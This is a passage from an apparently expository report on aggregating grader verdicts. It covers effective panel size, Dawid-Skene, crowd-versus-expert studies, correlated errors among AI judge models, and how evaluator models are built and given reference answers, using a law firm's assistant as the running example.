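An average of n fully independent graders would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent graders who would do as well as the actual group:

effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, this approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Graders (k) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
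| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of 0.4, a firm that went from three lawyers to 25 would gain less than one lawyer's worth of information. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes, which depend on more than the correlation between pairs of lawyers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent graders on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. That is roughly twice the figure for the study's nine AI graders. Kohli simulated each group of ten by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected for each question, so the correlation between their errors must come from the questions, some of which mislead many people at once. The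 true figures may be lower, because Kohli treated the majority label among the 100 as correct, so mistakes shared by most people were not counted as errors.

Averaging reduces only the independent part of the error, so adding graders can't bring the typical error below the bias they all share. Suppose every lawyer scores answers out of 100 and gives five points too many, with an additional independent error that has a standard deviation of ten points. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is 11.2 points with one lawyer, 5.4 with 25 and 5.1 with 100. The firm could discover the bias only by comparing the scores with a standard that doesn't share it.

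### How many graders a wanted reliability takes

Psychologists have a formula for planning the size of a panel, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If one grader's scores have reliability R, the average of k graders has reliability

R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

The usual estimate of R is the correlation between two graders' scores on the same answers. Solving for k gives the number of graders needed for a target reliability T:

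k = T(1 − R) / (R(1 − T)).

EuroExec's correlations were 0.29 for the general rubric and 0.52 for the checklist. At those values, a reliability of 0.8 would take ten experts per answer with the rubric and four with the checklist, and a reliability of 0.9 would take 23 and nine. For the two experts EuroExec used, the formula gives reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.68. Better criteria can therefore save more expert time than any method of combining verdicts.

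The Spearman-Brown formula looks almost the same as the one for the effective number of graders, but its R is the correlation between graders' scores, while r in the other formula is the correlation between their errors. R also rises when graders share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, so the Spearman-Brown formula predicts only reliability, not validity.

### Learning whose votes to trust

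A majority vote gives a careless grader as much say as a careful one. If the firm knew how often each lawyer was right, it could weight the votes. For independent graders who wrongly accept and wrongly reject equally often, the best weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the grader's chance of being right. A lawyer who is right 90% of the time then counts as much as about five lawyers who are right 60% of the time.

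Graders' error rates are usually unknown because nobody has the true verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where doctors note the same facts and make errors. Their method estimates the true labels and the error rates together, alternating between the two.

Suppose lawyers A, B and C each mark the same 200 answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the majority accepts half of the answers in each row of this table and rejects the rest.

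| Votes | Answers | Chance the majority is right, first pass | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 94 | 99% | 99% |
| A alone disagrees | 22 | 64% | 22% |
| B alone disagrees | 42 | 89% | 95% |
| C alone disagrees | 42 | 89% | 95% |

The first step is to guess the true labels, and the majority verdict is a good enough guess. The second is to estimate each lawyer's error rate by counting how often they disagree with the majority. A disagrees on 22 of the 200 answers, so A seems to be right 89% of the time. B and C each disagree on 42, so each seems to be right 79% of the time.

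The third step re-weights the votes. A can disagree with the other two graders in two ways. Either A is wrong and the other two are right, with probability 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069, or A is right and the other two are wrong, with probability 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. The majority is right in 64% of these cases, so its answer still wins, but with much less certainty than before.

The steps then repeat, with these probabilities in place of the first guess. Each of the 22 answers now counts as 64% of a mistake by A and 36% of a mistake by both B and C, which lowers the estimates for B and C to 75%. By the third pass, the two sides are equally likely to be right, and after that the method favours A. It settles on 95% for A and 70% for B and C, and overrules the majority on all 22 answers, because B and C disagree with each other on 84 answers, while each disagrees with A on only 64. Dawid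 and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes many passes here.

The method generally estimates the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, along with how common each label is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three graders vote for category 1, but the probability that category 1 is correct is only 11%. Category 1 is rare, the two graders who chose it often apply it by mistake, and the third seldom misses it. Estimating the rates separately matters most when graders make one kind of error more often than the other. In simulations with three graders for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method raised accuracy from 85.4% under majority vote to 88.7%. When the simulated graders missed one class more often than the other, it raised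 accuracy from 79.4% to 88.1%.

However, the simulated errors were independent, as the method assumes. This means that once the true label of an answer is known, one grader's mistake doesn't help predict whether another made the same one. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that if this assumption holds, three graders whose votes carry some information are enough to recover the error rates. The method's repeated steps can still stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

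If graders' errors are not independent, the method can favor a mistaken majority. Suppose B and C trained with the same out-of-date guide. A is right about all 200 answers, while B and C are both wrong about the same 40, and each is wrong about a different ten besides. B and C then disagree with each other on only 20 answers, while each disagrees with A on 50. The method therefore estimates A's accuracy at 78% and B's and C's at 95%, when the true figures are 100% and 75%. It also gives the majority a 99% chance of being right on the 40 answers where it is wrong. A plain majority vote would get the same 40 answers wrong, but it would not assign them a misleading probability.

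Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that knowing each grader's true error rates does not fix this. In their example, two of three graders tend to vote together. For one pattern of votes in which those two split, assuming independence gives a label a 97% probability when its true probability is 4%. They also prove that if most of a group are sometimes wrong together, the group can keep making a fixed share of errors however large it grows, even when each member is better than chance. Modeling how the votes depend on each other can help. On one task with six AI graders, such a model was right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for weighted voting. In Kohli's tests of AI graders on one dataset, the Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, 70.7% against 72.0%.

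The firm can guard against this by including some answers whose verdicts it trusts. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a labelling system that can use such answers to make its first estimates of the graders' error rates. This is a better starting point than the majority's opinion, but later passes can still move back towards the majority unless the trusted labels stay fixed.

The method also assumes that every item has a single true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to safety ratings from large groups of people and estimated that the raters recognised a safe item only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. It seems more likely that they disagreed about what is safe, which the method can only record as error.

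### How many non-experts match one expert?

If independent graders are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine is about as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, it takes about forty. With real graders, the benefit depends on how accurate each one is and how much their mistakes overlap.

In the classic study, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. They collected ten answers per item. In one task, people rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed each of six emotions, and how positive or negative the headlines were overall. Snow and colleagues compared how well the average of several workers' ratings correlated with the experts' ratings and how well one expert's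 ratings correlated with the other experts'. On average, it took four workers to match one expert.

The number of workers needed varied widely around that average. Two were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short. Matching an expert was also a fairly low bar, since a single expert's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the other experts' ratings. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task with a right answer, the majority vote of ten matched the answer key on 89.7% of items, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96%. Weighting the workers by their measured error rates on items with known labels raised accuracy by an average of four percentage points. On one item, nine of ten workers correctly voted against the key.

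Passonneau and Carpenter later took 45 words and had up to 25 Mechanical Turk workers choose the dictionary sense of each word in about 1,000 sentences. They combined the votes with the Dawid-Skene method and concluded that the result was preferable to one trained annotator's label. However, the trained annotators were college students, and the study had no independent key to show which labels were right.

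Recent studies generally report how often a crowd agrees with an expert, but don't work out how many non-experts equal one expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Pooling clearly but moderately improved agreement with the expert, from an average kappa of 0.65 for individual workers to 0.73 for the majority.

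How much a crowd can help depends heavily on the task. *CleanPatrick* (2025) compared crowd workers with medical experience against dermatologists at checking skin images. The two groups agreed on 96% of images when spotting irrelevant pictures or near-duplicates, but on only 67% when spotting wrong labels. Marking the firm's legal answers is more like spotting wrong labels. A layperson can see whether an answer addresses the question, but can't tell from the text that a court has overruled the case it cites. Non-experts may well be right less than half the time on such answers, in which case adding more of them would make the majority verdict wrong more often.

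### Choosing a rule for combining verdicts

The rule for combining votes determines which kind of error remains. Suppose 700 of the firm's 1,000 answers are truly acceptable, and three lawyers with independent errors each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. On average, the same votes give very different results under different rules:

| Rule | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Assistant's score |
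|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer decides | 70 | 60 | 69% |
| Majority accepts | 20 | 31 | 71% |
| All three must accept | 190 | 2 | 51% |
| One acceptance is enough | 1 | 146 | 85% |

The majority rule reduces both kinds of error and gives a score close to the true 70%. A unanimity rule accepts almost no bad answers, but it rejects more than a quarter of the good ones, and adding a fourth lawyer would increase that share. Unanimity makes sense for deciding which answers can go to clients unchecked, where a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong rejection, but it is a poor way to measure how good the assistant is. If the lawyers tend to miss the same faults, the unanimity rule will accept more bad answers than the table shows.

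For numerical scores, the main choice is between the average and the median, which is the middle score. The average uses every score, and it is more precise when errors follow a bell curve. In that case, a large panel that uses the median needs over 50% more graders to be as precise. But one extreme score can move the average far more than the median. If three lawyers give an answer 72, 70 and 20, the average is 54 and the median is 70. A gap that large is reason enough to ask the lawyers about it before combining their scores.

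The median also works under a weaker condition than the average. *Jury Theorems* describes a result by Michael Morreau for a fixed list of grades. If graders are independent and alike, the median of a large panel is almost certain to be the correct grade, as long as the difference between their chances of grading too high and too low is smaller than their chance of being exactly right. The average is correct only if the errors cancel out exactly. Both conditions are harder to meet near the top or bottom of a scale, because a grader who misjudges a perfect answer can only mark it too low.

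The Dawid-Skene method can also handle grades by treating each one as a separate category. According to *AGORA* (2026), which compares ways of combining ratings, treating grades this way is wrong when quality varies continuously, so the plain average is the safer starting point for a long scale.

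## Does a panel of AI models give independent votes?

AI models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, so a panel of nine can give only about as much information as two independent graders. The argument for such panels assumes that models with different makers and training data will make different mistakes, so that when one model is wrong, the others can outvote it.

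Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when most evaluations relied on a single large model, usually GPT-4. They replaced it with three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, each model checked whether an answer contained the reference answer, and the majority decided. The panel's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much to run.

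Much of this gain came from GPT-4 being a poor grader for the task. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel beat its best member by only 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, and did slightly worse on the third. But the best member varied between sets, and using a panel means evaluators don't have to guess which model it will be. A panel also dilutes biases that only one member has. On one dataset, each model's score was most inflated when it graded its own answers, and two other graders can outvote that bias.

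### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli measured how independently nine models vote. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, each model judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common label among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the formula for the effective number of graders gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6 independent graders.

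The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. To find out how accurate the majority would have been if the models had voted independently, Kohli estimated how often each model mistook one label for another, separately for pairs of low, medium and high difficulty. Kohli then simulated each model's votes independently at those rates, and the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time.

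The simulation accounts only roughly for some pairs being harder than others. It measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, which misses pairs that are easy for people but hard for models. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the 22-point gap when it was divided into three levels and 13.5% when it was divided into ten, so a finer measure might explain more.

Shared mistakes also make a unanimous vote less reassuring. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent models of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Every model was wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

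Kohli repeated the analysis on two more sets of language questions and on RewardBench, which asks which of two chatbot answers is better:

| Dataset | Nine models are worth | Ten people are worth | Panel right | Best model right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 4.8 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 4.0 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
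| RewardBench | 2.0 | – | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The figures for people come from groups simulated from the 100 human labels, and they probably flatter people somewhat.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent graders. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

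### Are the shared errors really errors?

The answer key is only the answer that people chose most often, and Kohli took a third of the sentence pairs from those that people disagreed about most. Suppose one sentence of a pair says that a man is carrying a surfboard and the other says that he is going surfing. Some people will say that the second sentence follows from the first, and others that it might be true. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 the other, nine models that all give the answer chosen by the 45 are all marked wrong.

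Many of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong seem to be ambiguous in this way. Thirty-six came from the third of pairs with the most human disagreement, and on 22 less than half the crowd chose the official label. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent graders.

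*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested the objection more directly, with 32 models on the same three collections of language questions. Scored against the crowd's favourite label, the 32 models matched 2.0 to 2.2 graders, no more than Kohli's nine models did. Li and colleagues then replaced the single correct label with the whole spread of human answers, so that a reading many people share counts as a smaller error. The 32 models reproduced that spread as accurately as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would on the three collections. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise this number above about 4.

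They also calculated higher figures, from 4.2 to 6.5, by measuring how varied the models' departures from the human answers were. This variety doesn't make a panel accurate, because its models can be wrong in many different ways. Counting defensible readings as errors exaggerates the overlap on some tasks, but a panel of 32 models equivalent to two to four people is still very redundant.

RewardBench is a useful check because each of its questions has a definite official answer. But errors in those answers could make models look more alike than they are. Suppose nine independent models are each right 95% of the time and 3% of the official answers are wrong. Nearly all the models would be marked wrong on that 3%, and the formula would treat the panel as equivalent to about 2.5 independent graders. Such a panel would still score 97%, well above any of its members. The real panel scored 92.7%,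 almost three points below its best member, so the models must also have shared some real mistakes.

### Hundreds of models, and newer ones

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrong, using 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

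Models from the same company overlapped more in their wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to build an independent panel from the best models available. Part of the reason may be that good models mostly fail on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues don't report how often two people choose the same wrong answer, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the overlap is specific to AI.

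Shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it generally overrated less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Five models regraded 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. The five models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.27 with the users' votes, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 0.30. Three cheaper models from different companies all disagreed with the user in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected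 if their disagreements were independent.

But each comparison has only one user's vote, and if that user made an odd choice, every competent grader will disagree with it. Han and Kim therefore also looked at which of two chatbots won overall, where odd votes tend to cancel out. The three models shared a wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human winner. This suggests that odd votes account for a good deal of the 15.8%.

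Their results also show that agreement between two models reveals little without human votes, because a firm can't tell whether the second model is catching the first one's mistakes or sharing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the right winner for 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so checking one against the other added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with it removed most of Luna's mistakes, and seven of the remaining eight conclusions were right, but this left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion.

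### Weighting the votes and choosing the members

If models share errors, a better rule for combining their votes might recover some of the lost information. Kohli tried weighting each vote by the model's accuracy on questions with known answers, and the panel's score rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights that also accounted for which models err together raised the score on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. No rule came near the accuracy that independent votes would have given.

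In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to model the causes of shared error. Their method measures how the models' scores rise and fall together across a set of answers. It then separates links between particular models from a few hidden factors that affect many models at once. One factor should be the quality of the answers, and the others might be length or style. The method assumes that the strongest factor is quality and weights each model by how closely its scores follow it. A second version, for verdicts and preferences, sorts the models into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent.

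CARE did well on most of 12 datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small models. The largest improvement Zhao and colleagues report is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numerical scores. On the same dataset, CARE reduced error by about 9% compared with plain averaging, from 0.69 points to 0.62. Results can also differ considerably between versions of CARE. On one set of preferences, the first version was right 54.3% of the time and the second 69.5%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

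Zhao and colleagues ran one test that resembles the law firm's problem with lawyers who trust any answer that has plenty of citations. They used an existing dataset in which other researchers had used GPT-4 to add a fake citation to answers without changing their meaning. On a ten-point scale, the fake citations changed the panel's average score by 0.33 points and the CARE score by 0.23, so CARE removed some of the bias but left most of it.

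The main weakness is the assumption that quality is the strongest influence the models share. If length influenced all their judgments more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality and give the most weight to the models most biased toward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify which shared factor is quality. The firm would need such a set anyway to find out whether its models share a bias.

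Choosing the members more carefully may also help. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 models. The panel made up of the most accurate individual models was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with models ranked 15th or lower made the panel's errors much more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so gains this small could be partly luck. The search also requires known answers, which the firm would have to get from its lawyers.

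### When every model is too lenient

A vote can't remove a bias that most of the graders share, whether they are too strict or too lenient. The three-model medical jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), for example, was consistently stricter than the expert panels. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, the model graders were too lenient. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then each model graded all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts graded the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

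Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (high sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (very low specificity). A majority vote of all 14 had a specificity of only 19.2%. No voting rule could have solved this completely, because about a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 models.

Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, which rejects an item if even a few votes are against it. Their best version required four rejections out of 14. They used it to estimate how much of each of six models' feedback was valid. After they repaired badly formatted verdicts, the veto's largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. Before the repairs, the majority vote had been off by as much as 14.8 points, while missing verdicts hardly affected the veto.

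The veto still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. Its overall score was nearly right because two kinds of error almost cancelled. Among 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52, giving a score of 93.5% instead of 92.5%. If the firm's 1,000 legal answers included 300 bad ones and its models had the same error rates, the veto would accept 207 of the bad answers, and the score would be 88% instead of 70%. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find the best threshold, and anyone with a different mix of good and bad answers would have to find it again.

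Their other remedy uses the human labels to estimate how lenient each model is. A grader's measured pass rate depends on the true rate of good answers and on the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The 14 models grade one another, which gives 196 measured pass rates. A regression uses these to estimate 42 unknowns: each model's true rate of good feedback, and its sensitivity and specificity as a grader. Without any human labels, the estimates were up to 15.8 points off, because good feedback and lenient graders both raise pass rates. Human labels for one model's feedback made the regression about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

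That last figure is an average of six errors, while the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six, so comparing them makes the regression look better than it is. The regression also assumes that a grader is equally lenient towards every model's answers, which is doubtful if graders overlook mistakes they would make themselves.

### Asking one model several times

Some panels consist of repeated runs of one model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes between a model's inconsistency across runs, its systematic bias, and disagreement between models. Repeated runs reduce only the inconsistency, which is often small. When Norman and colleagues repeated their tests of Qwen 3 8B on a set of difficult comparisons, its verdicts were almost the same each time, with a reliability of 0.98. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 36.7% of the comparisons.

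Repeating an evaluation helps most when a model raises many false alarms that it doesn't raise again. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools used by millions of teachers. The company has 21 automatic evaluators, each of which checks AI responses for one fault, such as excessive praise or a factual error. Human analysts review the flagged responses, and most of the flags were false alarms.

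MagicSchool ran the same model up to five times and flagged a response only if every run failed it. If a model wrongly fails a good response on 20% of runs, three runs will all fail it only 0.8% of the time. A response that it fails on 95% of runs will still be flagged 86% of the time. Unanimity therefore offers little protection against a mistake the model makes consistently. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses were no worse. Extra runs of the upgraded model would probably have repeated most of those errors.

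At the same time, the company also chose the best model for each evaluator and rewrote the rubrics so that only clear, serious faults counted. On a test set of 2,482 AI responses, the old evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were right, so precision (the share of flags that are right) rose from 0.6% to 49%.

The panels can't have contributed much of that improvement. In an early trial on three evaluators, Rohlfs and colleagues kept the rubrics the same and went from one run to three, which reduced flagging by about 40% on average. If panels had removed 40% of all 4,002 flags without losing any of the 24 correct ones, precision would have reached only 1%. Requiring unanimity can only remove flags, so it can't explain the increase in correct ones. Five of the final evaluators don't use a panel, including the one for reading level, which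 went from flagging 11.3% of responses to none. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics were the main cause.

Even the combined improvement is somewhat uncertain. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 responses, so the results may be worse on new ones. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand.

To check that the stricter conditions for a flag didn't hide serious faults, the team wrote 570 responses with obvious ones, and the new evaluators caught them all. Subtler faults are more likely to slip through, because one run that misses the fault is enough to pass a response. If a model flags a fault on 80% of runs, all five runs will flag it only 33% of the time. MagicSchool records split verdicts separately, and Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using the unanimity rule for live moderation. The firm would have the same reason to avoid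 it when deciding which answers are safe to send to clients.

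## How is an evaluator model built?

An evaluator model follows much the same steps from answer to score whether it works from instructions alone or has been trained to grade. Suppose the firm wants to grade its assistant's answer to the Sixth Circuit question about a disability that makes commuting difficult.

A program first assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will read. It contains the grading instructions, the question, the assistant's answer and any supporting material, such as the cases the answer cites. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical set of instructions for comparing two answers. They tell the model to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the answers' length or order affect its choice. The model must then write a short explanation, followed by a letter in square brackets for the better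 answer or a tie. The firm would need different instructions, because an answer that states the law should not be rewarded for creativity.

The model writes its reasoning and then its verdict. A second program finds the verdict in the text and records 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. The assistant's score is the average over all 1,000 answers.

This last step can also fail if the evaluator runs out of space before it reaches a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an evaluator model that scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, a test made of difficult pairs of answers, but 83.7 when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the limit cut off some of its reasoning. If the firm's software counted a missing verdict as a rejection, the assistant would lose marks because the evaluator's reasoning was too long.

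A program can also use the probability that the model assigns to the word "acceptable" instead of the written verdict. This produces a finer score, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes such probabilities as badly overconfident. If they were reliable, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 would be acceptable. The firm should check whether this holds for answers its lawyers have graded before it relies on the scores.

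### Pairs, grades and rubrics

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of evaluator models. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to maths. GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Expert work may be harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners'.

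Zheng and colleagues described two basic formats, pairwise comparison and single-answer grading. Either can include a correct answer for the evaluator to consult. Many evaluations now use a third format, in which the evaluator checks the output against a rubric, item by item.

| Format | Verdict on the commuting answer | What the firm can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Better than the old assistant's answer | How often the new assistant wins |
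| Single grade | 7 out of 10 | The average grade, or the share above a cut-off |
| Rubric | Yes or no on each of nine criteria | The share of answers that meet every criterion, and which ones fail most |

Pairwise comparison is useful for detecting small differences that separate grades might miss. But evaluator models often favour the answer in one position, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of assistants. Comparing thirteen assistants on one question takes 78 pairs, or 156 runs if each pair is judged in both orders, while grading each answer separately takes 13 runs.

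The bigger problem for the firm is that a win doesn't mean an answer is acceptable. If the new assistant wins on 550 questions, loses on 350 and ties on 100, its win rate is 60%, counting a tie as half a win. It could achieve that with mostly bad answers if the old assistant's were worse.

A single grade addresses the firm's question directly, but somebody has to set the pass mark. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute grades are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the evaluator model changes. If a new version scores every answer one point lower, no pairwise choice changes, but every answer that had exactly the pass mark now fails.

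A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) had experts write 66 criteria for grading Russian-language AI outputs. Each text is graded only on the criteria that suit its type and task. Most criteria have three possible scores (0, 1 or 2), with a written rule for each, while those for major violations are yes-or-no.

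How the firm combines the criteria matters as much as how it words them. Suppose a good answer must meet all nine criteria, and the evaluator model recognises a met criterion 90% of the time, roughly the sensitivity GPT-5.4 had on *Legal Research Bench*. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass a perfect answer only 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time. Its mistakes probably cluster on certain answers, so the figure would be higher. Scoring answers by the share of criteria met avoids this compounding, but an answer that relies on an overruled case could then score eight out of nine. The firm could fail any answer that misses one of a few critical criteria and use the others only for the grade.

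### Judging without knowing the answer

Early evaluator models sometimes misgraded problems they could solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. Telling it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer (a worked solution to compare with) reduced them to 3.

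The reference answers for MT-Bench came from GPT-4. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 reference answers for maths and reasoning and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They corrected these and added 160 questions written by finance professionals, with reference answers. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six AI models as correct or incorrect, and five of those models graded the same answers. Because the five had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

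This table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa:

| What GPT-4o received | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, no reference | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise, its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise, an expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Single grade, no reference | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Single grade, its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Single grade, an expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

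Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was poor at grading responses to questions it couldn't answer itself, and its own wrong answer tended to make its grading worse. The pairwise figures are higher partly because each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, which real pairs often don't.

A wrong reference answer can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five evaluator models had a kappa of 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with one written by an expert. When Krumdick and colleagues made the experts' answers wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. It was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed were correct. The firm's lawyers might therefore save time by checking a model's drafts instead of writing each reference answer themselves.

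These figures probably make the reference answers look better than they are, because the experts also had them while grading. If a reference contained an unnoticed mistake, the experts and the model could both mark a correct answer wrong, and their agreement would count in the model's favour.

### What a newer model still needs

A much stronger model has the same difficulty when it cannot work out the answer from what it has. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about research on perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain group of devices. They calculated the true answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems then produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded them all under three conditions:

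| What Opus 5.5 received | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Measured score (true score 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and answer key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Question, answer and retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Question and answer only | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |

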